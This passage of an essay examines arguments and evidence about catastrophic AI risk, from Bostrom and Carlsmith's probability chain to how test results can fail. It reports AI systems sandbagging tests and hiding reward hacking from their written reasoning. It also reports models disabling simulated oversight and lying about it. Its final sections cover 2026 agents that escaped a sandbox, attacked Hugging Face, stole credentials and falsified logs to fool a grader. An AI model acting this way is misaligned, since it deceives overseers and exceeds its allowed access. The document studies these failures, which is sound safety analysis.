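The case for concern is hard to summarise because it draws on theorems about proxies, the sociology of industrial accidents and estimates of research speed. In 2015, a report by Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, called Bostrom's argument about loss of control "difficult to briefly summarize and highly speculative". Two of Open Philanthropy's main judgments were that nobody clearly knew how to build an advanced AI agent without such dangers, and that machine learning had progressed much further in acquiring knowledge than in acquiring suitable goals. In footnotes to both, it wrote that its reasoning was hard to summarise and came from reading and many informal conversations.

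Outsiders can't check an informal conversation, and gaps can be harder to spot in a long, loosely connected case than in a short one. But a complicated subject may need a long explanation, and Open Philanthropy looked for signs that it was wrong by contacting senior computer scientists, attending a conference on the subject and reading critics' replies to Bostrom. It found the replies largely unconvincing because many missed the best arguments. Some discussed conscious machines with hostile emotions, for example, when the concern was a system that faithfully pursues a badly specified goal.

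In the conference talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) found that little had been written on either side of the debate. The published case for catastrophic accidents consisted mostly of Bostrom's book and of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early proponent. Hardly any sceptics had replied point by point, but many AI researchers who encountered a short version of the case found it implausible. Garfinkel thought their reaction should be taken seriously but still favoured more work on AI safety, partly because so few people were doing it.

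### Several arguments for one conclusion

At a conference in 2019, the researcher Richard Ngo noticed that people who agreed on the importance of AI safety had very different reasons for it. Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, listed six, and thought a person could accept any one of them without the rest:

- A superintelligent system would pursue its goal as far as possible, and nobody can write down a goal that covers everything people value.
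- Even with a perfect description of the right goal, nobody knows how to make a system try to achieve it.
- Systems built with familiar methods could come to run the economy and make decisions too complex for people to correct.
- No person or institution can safely hold so much power for very long, even with obedient AI.
- People could misuse AI, or trust it with huge projects in which a software fault would be catastrophic.
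- AI will change the world so much that its direction deserves attention, whatever the details.

Some of these arguments are not about accidents, and the fifth mixes accidents with misuse. A summary of all six will be vague, but one that picks a single argument will leave out the reasons other people find most convincing. The list has also grown to ten in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which includes counterarguments.

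Ngo thought the number of arguments was weak evidence against their quality, because one strong argument would be enough and weak ones are easy to invent. But Ngo also compared concern about AI to concern about nuclear weapons before anyone had built them. People could have worried that a state would use one deliberately, that one would go off by accident, that the chain reaction would be much larger than expected, or that the weapons would destabilise politics. Those reasons have little in common, and some look worse in hindsight, but the overall concern was justified.

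Ngo later decided that the first three arguments and part of the sixth were versions of a single argument, in which AI replaces humans as the most intelligent species. This makes the case look less scattered, and it also means that the overlapping arguments aren't independent evidence.

### Misleading examples and words

In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI that manages a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. Bostrom's point was that a system could understand what people wanted and still pursue something else. Open Philanthropy repeated the example in 2015 but considered that exact scenario unlikely. The story is easy to remember, but it can suggest that the danger comes from a stupid machine misunderstanding an order.

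Garfinkel also objected that the factory owner gives a goal to a superintelligence that is already finished, whereas in machine learning, roughly speaking, developers provide the goal or feedback first and the system becomes capable afterwards. Such systems can also learn things nobody can specify precisely, such as how to recognise a face, so it isn't obvious why human preferences should be especially hard to learn. This weakens the example more than the argument behind it, because feedback can still reward the wrong behaviour, as it did with the claw that only seemed to grasp a ball.

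The risk is also hard to summarise because the word "intelligence" has more than one meaning, and a summary that uses it for both sides of a dispute without distinguishing them will make one side look foolish. Bales and colleagues explain that Bostrom uses the word to mean skill at finding effective ways to reach a goal. In that sense, a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and Müller and Cannon accept that this might be true. They object that an intelligent system would revise its goals, but they mean a richer kind of intelligence, which they think a system would need in order to threaten humanity.

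### How the case changed

Bostrom's 2014 book assumed that superintelligence was likely to arrive through a sudden jump in one system's capabilities. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski 2019) showed how much of the book's case depended on that assumption. A jump could give one system a decisive lead, and it would leave people no time to learn by trial and error. The assumption also helped explain how a system could hide its goals until it was too strong to stop, since with gradual progress people would presumably see weaker systems try to do this and fail.

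By 2019, other writers had dropped parts of the argument. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace kept the concern about misaligned goals but not the sudden jump in AI capabilities, and argued that widely used AI systems could slowly push human values aside. Others turned to misuse, war between great powers or the effects of competition. Adamczewski found that these newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's. They also raised the question of why, if progress is gradual, people wouldn't fix the problem while AI systems are still weak. One reader replied that people might see the problem but find it hard to fix, and keep using the systems because they worked well enough.

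Garfinkel warned of "justification drift", in which a community's conclusion stays the same while its reasons change. This can be a sign of motivated reasoning. When Ngo raised a similar worry, an early proponent answered that many of the supposedly new arguments were old ones that had received less attention. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) also thought the basic argument about powerful agents with the wrong goals had stayed much the same.

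In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), 69% of the researchers who responded had become less convinced of Bostrom's scenario since their first year in the field. Some may have become less convinced only because they came to think that another kind of catastrophe would happen first.

People were right to revise the case for this risk as AI changed. But losing an important assumption should usually make them at least slightly less confident in the conclusion, unless they find equally good support elsewhere. It would be suspicious if every revision left their confidence unchanged.

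### How the form of an argument affects the answer

Carlsmith asked whether, by 2070, AI systems would seek power and cause an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential). To make the case easier to examine, he divided it into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
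| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help them | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
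| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 raised the estimate to more than 10%. Karnofsky's claim also covers less extreme outcomes. On the 2021 figures, the chance of a global catastrophe by this route would be between 5.1%, the estimate for existential catastrophe, and 13.5%, the estimate for more than $1 trillion of damage. Damage just above that threshold need not be a global catastrophe, since $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

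Small changes to the probabilities change the result a lot. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on mood.

Long chains of this kind can make a risk look too small. People hesitate to call anything certain, and an analyst who never goes above 90% would give a chain of ten true statements a probability of at most 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. People may also underestimate how much one step would change the odds of the next. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and three things must go wrong, each with a 90% chance if control is hard and 10% if it is easy. Each has a 50% chance overall, so multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 36.5%, because the three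 failures tend to happen together.

A catastrophe could also happen outside the chain. Carlsmith notes that someone might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The estimate excludes accidents that involve no power-seeking, such as a failure of tightly coupled systems.

A list of ways AI could cause a catastrophe can make the risk look too large. People who think the risk is high often say that there are many ways for things to go wrong, but Sempere (2023) was not so sure in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*. Suppose someone lists ten routes to catastrophe and gives each a 5% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But suppose all ten require AI systems far more capable than any person, and such systems have a 10%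 chance of existing in the period. If each route has a 50% chance once the systems exist, each still has a 5% chance overall, but the total can't exceed 10%, however many such routes are added. A list of dangers also leaves out the ways people could stop a catastrophe, and there may be many.

### What studies of disagreement have found

People who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about how a catastrophe would happen. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent their survey to 135 AI safety and governance researchers and received 75 responses. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability that each of five scenarios was the cause. One was Bostrom's, two involved other kinds of misaligned AI, and the last two were war and misuse. The median estimates for the five were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for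 "other scenarios" was 20%. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. Respondents' median confidence in their estimates was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied a deeper disagreement by bringing together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters" with excellent forecasting records (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for evidence that would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, while the typical concerned participant spent 31.

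| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (before the project) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (after the project) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI has severe effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain most of the gap. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and put little trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group trusted such arguments more, and pointed out that more intelligent species had often driven others to extinction. One commenter on the study suggested that the historical record favours the sceptics, and that the concerned group had to rely on theory because it was predicting a break with that record. Another thought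 this was probably true, but replied that an argument that cannot persuade good forecasters is probably not good enough. Both commenters are partly right, but a good record on short-term questions may be little evidence of how well someone can predict an event 80 years away.

The study also had few participants, and they were far from typical. Many in the concerned group were recruited through Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The most useful result may be that both groups said they would respond to evidence of dangerous abilities, such as a finding by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown.

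*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) suggests that part of the gap could come from using a single probability to express both evidence and ignorance. For example, a die might have a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides you have not seen. The probability of rolling a star is at least one in six, but it could be as high as four in six. If you judge only by the sides you have seen, it is one in three.

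Lohn divides an opinion about catastrophe into evidence for it (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance, which add up to 1. The probability is C / (C + N). In Lohn's invented example, a sceptic with C = 0.0005 and N = 0.4995 gives a probability of 0.1%, while a concerned person with the same C but N = 0.0015 gives 25%. These two disagree only about the amount of evidence against a catastrophe. The participants' reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for one, but the example still shows why it is worth asking forecasters how much they think they know.

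Newer surveys also find wide disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% thought people generally overstated them. Most (63%) had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence". The least concerned experts knew the least about such ideas, which might mean that learning about the arguments makes people worry, or that worried people read more about them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three of 24 AI risks that worried them most for 2025–2030. Only 26.8% chose the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks.

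Estimates of the risk depend heavily on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% for the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The paper compares this with the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a similar question in 2023. The researchers' median was 5%, but their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures. One researcher who took part in the 2023 survey said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

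Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 241 AI models agreed much more closely than human experts do. But the models probably learned from many of the same texts, including published expert polls, so their answers add little independent evidence.

### Four questions that divide the views

Many of these studies ask about extinction or a permanent loss of human power, which Karnofsky's claim does not require. For global catastrophes in general, four narrower questions are easier to compare with evidence:

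1. Can developers find and fix dangerous failures in advance? Those who worry about misaligned goals expect some failures to stay hidden during testing, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary engineering to contain most of them.
2. Do small accidents give warning of large ones? Airlines learned from crashes, but some failures might appear only in AI systems that are already very capable or very widely used.
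3. How fast and how surprising are gains in capability? Slow, predictable progress would leave time to repair mistakes, and an intelligence explosion might leave almost none.
4. Can institutions respond in time? Even a clear warning is of little use if companies and governments can't agree on what to do, or if competition keeps them from doing it.

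## Whether dangerous failures can be found and fixed in advance

Karnofsky was a sceptic before he made AI a priority. He first came across the argument about misaligned AI in 2007, and for years he was struck most by how few people with relevant expertise endorsed it. He guessed that the experts had strong reasons not to worry and weren't bothering to reply. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains why he no longer believed that guess.

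### The search for a good counterargument

Karnofsky's best guess at the experts' unstated reason was a distinction between tools and agents. An AI tool would work out an answer and leave people to act on it, so perhaps nobody would need to build an agent that could escape control. He argued this at length in 2012.

In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, the longer version of his account, published by Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky writes that he met more people who worked on AI after moving to San Francisco in 2013. He got the impression that most of their colleagues had no interest in AI risk or feared looking unserious, but had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Instead the book attracted a lot of favourable attention, and he saw no AI researcher use his tool argument against it. Advances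 in reinforcement learning also suggested to him that agents might be easier to build than tools.

He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, because the risks mixed technical and social questions and did not match any problem researchers already faced. He called his reasons "difficult to summarize and far from conclusive", and thought that still holding his old view was not necessarily unreasonable.

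A failed search is evidence that there is nothing to find, but how strong that evidence is depends on how good the search was. If you think there is a 50% chance that a strong counterargument exists, and your search had an 80% chance of finding it, then finding nothing should lower your estimate to 17%. If most of the people you asked had hardly thought about the question, the search might have had only a 30% chance of finding it, and your estimate should fall only to 41%. The second case is closer to what Karnofsky described.

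Even a perfect search would have shown only that nobody could yet prove the risk was small, not that the risk was large or that prevention would be hard. In 2016 nobody had built the systems in question, so neither side had much evidence.

In 2015, Karnofsky also found reason for concern in an open letter in which many prominent AI researchers called for work on making AI "robust and beneficial". He was unsure whether they meant to endorse research on loss of control. If they did, he thought the risk should be taken more seriously, and if they didn't, he took the letter as a sign that well-placed people were failing to examine the question. Both readings can support concern only if some other response would have reduced it, such as experts studying the argument and finding a serious flaw. Karnofsky did look for such a response, but the letter is still weak evidence because both readings lead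 to the same conclusion.

### Why prevention may be hard

The technical reasons in Karnofsky's May 2016 post are a better guide than experts' silence. One was that people may struggle to tell harmful behaviour from clever behaviour. Two months earlier, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that an expert commentator thought was a mistake, but it turned out to be excellent. People who learn to trust surprising behaviour because it has turned out well may also trust it when it is harmful.

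Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. An evaluator who relied on a general impression would have wrongly concluded that the systems had improved. This problem is much smaller where people can reliably check the result, as with a formal proof, and much larger for advice about a company's strategy or a country's defence.

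Karnofsky also thought that harmful behaviour might emerge only in complex real-world situations. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that failed in much the same way as the key collector. It learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when researchers moved the coin, it went to the old location. No number of tests with the coin in its usual place would have revealed the problem.

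One study found something similar in language models trained to sound warm or empathetic. They became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

His remaining reason was that measures to prevent such behaviour with confidence might be difficult and slow to put in place. Engineers can establish that a bridge is safe because they understand its materials and know roughly what loads it will carry. Karnofsky's organisation pointed out in 2015 that nobody knew how to do the same for a capable agent working in widely varying circumstances. That was still true in early 2026. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, although many mature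 safety-critical industries must meet numerical reliability standards.

For these reasons, a developer could test a system extensively, find no dangerous failures and still be wrong to think it safe, though none of them implies that prevention is impossible.

### What a clean test record shows

The calculation that called for about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to rule out a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 also works for tests. If a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, then n independent tests without a failure give an upper bound on p, at 95% confidence:

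(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in 10,000 tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
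| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 3 |

The bound is only an upper limit, so the true rate could be far lower. Most failures would also be harmless. But to rule out a rate of even one catastrophe per billion uses, a developer would need about 3 billion clean tests.

Testers can tighten the upper bound on the failure rate by trying to cause failures instead of sampling ordinary use. If their tests were 1,000 times as likely as ordinary use to trigger a failure, 10,000 clean results would lower the bound to 300 failures in a billion uses. But nobody can measure this factor for a failure that nobody has seen, so testers would struggle to know whether it was 1,000 or only 10.

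The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If a developer tried 100 situations with 100 slightly different wordings each, and the wording made no difference, the 10,000 tests would count as only 100 independent tests. The upper bound would then be about 3 in 100.

Context change does more damage, because the bound applies only to the kinds of situation that the developer tested. Let s be the share of real uses that are unlike any of the tests. The tests put no limit on failures in that share, so the bound on the overall failure rate becomes:

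(1 − s) × 3/n + s

If s is just 1%, the bound after 10,000 clean tests is slightly over 1%, or about 10 million failures in a billion uses. More tests of the same kind would hardly help, since even an infinite number would leave the bound at 1%. The developer needs different tests and has to guess which situations the existing ones miss. According to Bengio and colleagues, safeguards have failed when users put a harmful request in the past tense or wrote in a language rare in the training data.

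### Models that recognise tests

Karnofsky's later Cold Takes essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* explains why the approach used to test cars may not work for advanced AI. Car companies crash a few cars on purpose and let people drive others where there is little traffic, and the results are a good guide to what will happen on the road.

Developers who notice their AI systems deceiving people might change the training and then notice less deception. The systems may have become more honest, or they may have become better at deceiving or at predicting when someone would catch them. Karnofsky compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean until investigators found that he had been using banned drugs throughout.

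A system that holds back only while people can stop it would seem cooperative until it had enough power to turn on them. Developers can't run a real test of what a system would do if it could take control permanently.

The essay uses the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of a machine that passed its tests by recognising them. The company had programmed diesel engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guessed that regulators had caught Volkswagen by testing cars on the road and by working out how the software cheated. Neither method would be easy to apply to an AI system whose worst behaviour would appear only during a takeover and whose developers don't fully understand how it works.

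An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers deliberately cheated on emissions tests. In one evaluation that Bengio and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o3 model wrote that the task might be a test of its alignment, and raised the possibility of doing badly on purpose so that OpenAI would deploy it. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them a high score would lead to restrictions.

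These experiments used artificial situations, and a model that recognises a test may behave just as well outside it. But test awareness makes test results less informative in a way that an ordinary change of context does not. A car's tests miss a rare road condition by chance, and a more thorough tester would probably include it. If a model could recognise every test, however thorough, and behaved differently everywhere else, s would equal 1, and a clean test record would put no limit on failures.

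### Google's training accident

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers another way to find problems. The comments by o3 about being tested came from such reasoning. This reasoning is useful only if it reflects what the model is actually doing, and an accident at Google showed how training can make it unreliable.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

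| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking in its written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working well. If hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned in the reasoning, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

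In a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the model's reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The run was small and not part of any model Google released, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

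The accident is also somewhat encouraging, because Google was able to detect the increase in hacking. It examined the solutions as well as the reasoning, and the hacking was visible in the solutions. Such a check is possible for hacks that leave recognisable signs, but it would be much harder for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had seen before.

Developers may also not learn how far they can trust a model's reasoning until long after they release it. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any other current model. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet.

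### Methods that have worked

Optimists have better evidence than they had in 2016. Karnofsky worried in his essay that AI safety researchers were like doctors who could study only laboratory mice, because the models of the time were too weak to show the deception that might make later ones dangerous. That problem has eased, because researchers can now produce such behaviour in a safe setting and test remedies. Bengio and colleagues describe models that disabled simulated oversight after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs", and then made false statements about having done so.

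One remedy for covert misbehaviour is to train models against it. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained o3 to reason about a set of written rules against secretly working around its instructions. In a wide range of situations unlike those in training, the model's rate of covert misbehaviour fell from 13% to 0.4%. This shows that training can fix more than the exact cases developers have thought of.

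However, the trained model wrote more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that believing this made it behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. Bengio and colleagues also conclude that early methods reduce such behaviour without eliminating it, and that penalising it can teach models to evade monitoring.

Auditors have also found faults they did not know about in advance. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the systems that rated its answers, then challenged four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's training data and internal workings succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. Some of the successful teams used interpretability, the study of what happens inside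 a model as it produces an answer.

Later that year, Anthropic built AI agents to carry out such audits. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of its attempts. Combining the findings of many separate investigations raised the success rate to 42%. That is too low to rely on, but automated audits are easy to repeat, and they should improve as models do.

Researchers had planted that fault, but testing has also found faults that nobody planted. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic found that early versions were far too willing to follow harmful instructions in the text that sets up the model for a particular use, and largely corrected this. More recently, Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in Google's tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

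These results contradict the strong claim that developers can't find dangerous failures in advance. But they don't show that developers will find nearly all of them, as they would need to for a system capable of causing a global catastrophe.

### What would justify confidence

The strength of a clean audit as evidence of safety depends on how reliably the auditors find existing faults. Suppose that 20% of models have a dangerous hidden fault and that auditors never raise a false alarm. If they find 42% of faults, a model that passes still has a 13% chance of having one. If they find 75%, the chance is 6%, and if they find 99%, it is 0.25%.

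Developers could measure this rate by repeating the hidden-goal experiment many times, since four teams and one model are far too few. They could vary the fault and include some models without one, so that auditors don't know whether there is anything to find. The trials should also include models trained to hide their faults, because natural faults may be harder to detect than planted ones.

Tests would be more useful if they predicted how models fail in real use. Before releasing a model, a developer could publish how often it expects each kind of failure, and outsiders could compare these forecasts with the actual rates. Accurate forecasts over several generations of models, including for failures that only appeared in new situations, would be a good reason to trust the tests. But if models kept failing in ways the forecasts missed, passing even a long list of tests would be weak evidence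 of safety.

Developers could also be more confident if several methods gave the same result and were likely to fail independently. Under that condition, finding no sign of deception in a model's behaviour, written reasoning or internal workings would be strong evidence against deception. But training against one method can make it unreliable, as Google's accident showed, so developers have a reason to reserve some methods for checking and never train on their results. Interpretability is also still immature, and Bengio and colleagues warn that its results can mislead people who use it incorrectly.

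No amount of such evidence would directly show how a model would behave with a real opportunity to take control. Engineers face a milder version of this problem when they judge whether a bridge will survive the worst storm in a century. They rely on an understanding of steel and wind that they have tested in other ways. A comparable understanding of AI models would be the best reason for confidence, but nobody has it yet. The lack of it is a strong reason to limit a model's power, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

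## Whether small accidents give warning of large ones

Developers who can't find every dangerous failure in advance might still learn from the ones they miss, as airlines did. This works if failures become more serious gradually. A type of system that could one day do serious damage would first do minor damage of the same kind, and people would notice and fix the cause. Small accidents wouldn't give this warning if stronger systems failed in new ways or became good at hiding their failures.

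A simple model shows how much depends on the response. Suppose accidents of one kind keep happening until people fix the cause. Each accident has a probability q of being catastrophic. After each small one, there is a probability f that people notice it, understand it and remove the cause. The series ends in either a catastrophe or a fix, and the chance that it ends in a catastrophe is:

q / (q + (1 − q)f)

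| Chance that a small accident leads to a fix (f) | Chance of catastrophe if q = 1% | Chance of catastrophe if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% |
| 10% | 9% | 53% |
| 2% | 34% | 85% |

People don't need to learn from every accident. If they fix the cause half the time, a catastrophe is only about twice as likely as if they always did. But if they rarely fix it, even a kind of accident that is almost always harmless becomes dangerous. Systems that hide their failures lower f, the chance that people fix the cause, and systems whose first failure is large raise q, the chance that an accident is catastrophic.

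The accidents of 2026 are the best evidence so far about f, although one company, OpenAI, accounts for most of what is publicly known.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's review of its models' past activity had found nothing more severe than the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden answer.

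OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public, played a smaller part. All the agents were supposed to work alone and offline, and they had fewer safeguards than the models OpenAI sells. Instead, they left their isolated environment, exchanged messages and searched other companies' computers for help with the test.

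METR (2026), working with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files in the period it studied. About 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

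The agents had little to gain from attacking Hugging Face. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among them. Most agents had already found a way to cheat and get the right answer, but they believed the grader would also check how they had got it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that they attacked the company mainly to learn how to fool the grader. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

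| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. The staff on call decide that the evaluation can continue. |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents knocks out an internal software service. |
| 5–8 July | Security staff investigate, remove exposed credentials and rebuild the service. Evaluations restart, and the agents soon have a message board and internet access again. |
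| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly. |

People noticed the early signs but did not understand them. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May. They wiped it without realising what it was, as a side effect of rebuilding the service.

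On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials the agents had used and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

### Four explanations

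OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", a limited accident that shows a larger one of the same kind is possible. OpenAI's best evidence for this is that the behaviour built up gradually. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and some earned rewards for it. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, submitted a copy and scored highly.

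This explains the weeks of smaller incidents before the attack and implies that someone watching for them could have prevented it. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight, so the system may do less well on a failure that nobody has seen before.

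It was also not the first warning. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the METR and Redwood investigation, agrees the incident was a warning but fears no later warning will be as clear. The agents were trying to fool an automatic grader. They made little effort to hide from people and left behind tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read. But they also worked hard on ways to falsify the records of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts Cotra's team examined, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. The team discovered this on the second-to-last day of its investigation.

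Cotra gives the most weight to this tampering. The examples were small, fairly obvious trials, but more thorough ones might have gone unnoticed, and the same methods would work on records meant for people. In late August she expected that within six months leading agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She thinks they could then plausibly corrupt the company's monitoring and future models, and eventually take over.

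Her forecast about hidden operations is specific enough to test, but the six months do not end until February 2027. The later steps are much more speculative. The agents in July had one short-term aim, interfered with each other and crashed a service they depended on. Hiding for months would take patience and a reason to hide, and an agent trying to pass a test need not have either.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) has a much calmer tone. It uses Perrow's idea that accidents are inevitable in complex systems, and compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Morris, a graduate student, wanted to measure the size of the early internet and released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. An error made it spread far too fast, and within hours it reached about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the network.

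The worm did no lasting damage, and it showed how fragile the network was. It also led to the creation of the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, which began with four part-time workers. The essay concludes that such accidents are "a gift" when people can work out what happened.

The normal accident view explains well why nobody saw the whole problem. Hundreds of agents with separate tasks affected one another through a shared service, and different teams at OpenAI each knew part of what was happening. But the incident isn't quite a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because letting a suspicious run continue after an alert is closer to the management failures he blamed for Fukushima.

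Two differences also make the comparison with the worm less reassuring. Morris had designed the program to cover its tracks, but programmers in Massachusetts and California analysed it overnight because people can read a program's code. Nobody can yet read a neural network in the same way. The worm also stayed the same while people built defences, whereas AI companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones. The essay itself says that the work that began in 1988 took until about 2005, and that people do not have that long this time.

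Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the focus on rogue machines is misplaced. In an interview shared by the AI Now Institute, she said that "very basic engineering practices" could have "perfectly prevented" the incident. She thinks OpenAI benefits from describing its models as having intentions, because this excuses the company and makes its products look powerful. Khlaaf used to audit safety at sites such as nuclear plants, where critical systems often have no physical connection to the internet. OpenAI's test environment was connected to a service for downloading software, so she does not think it was sealed off at all.

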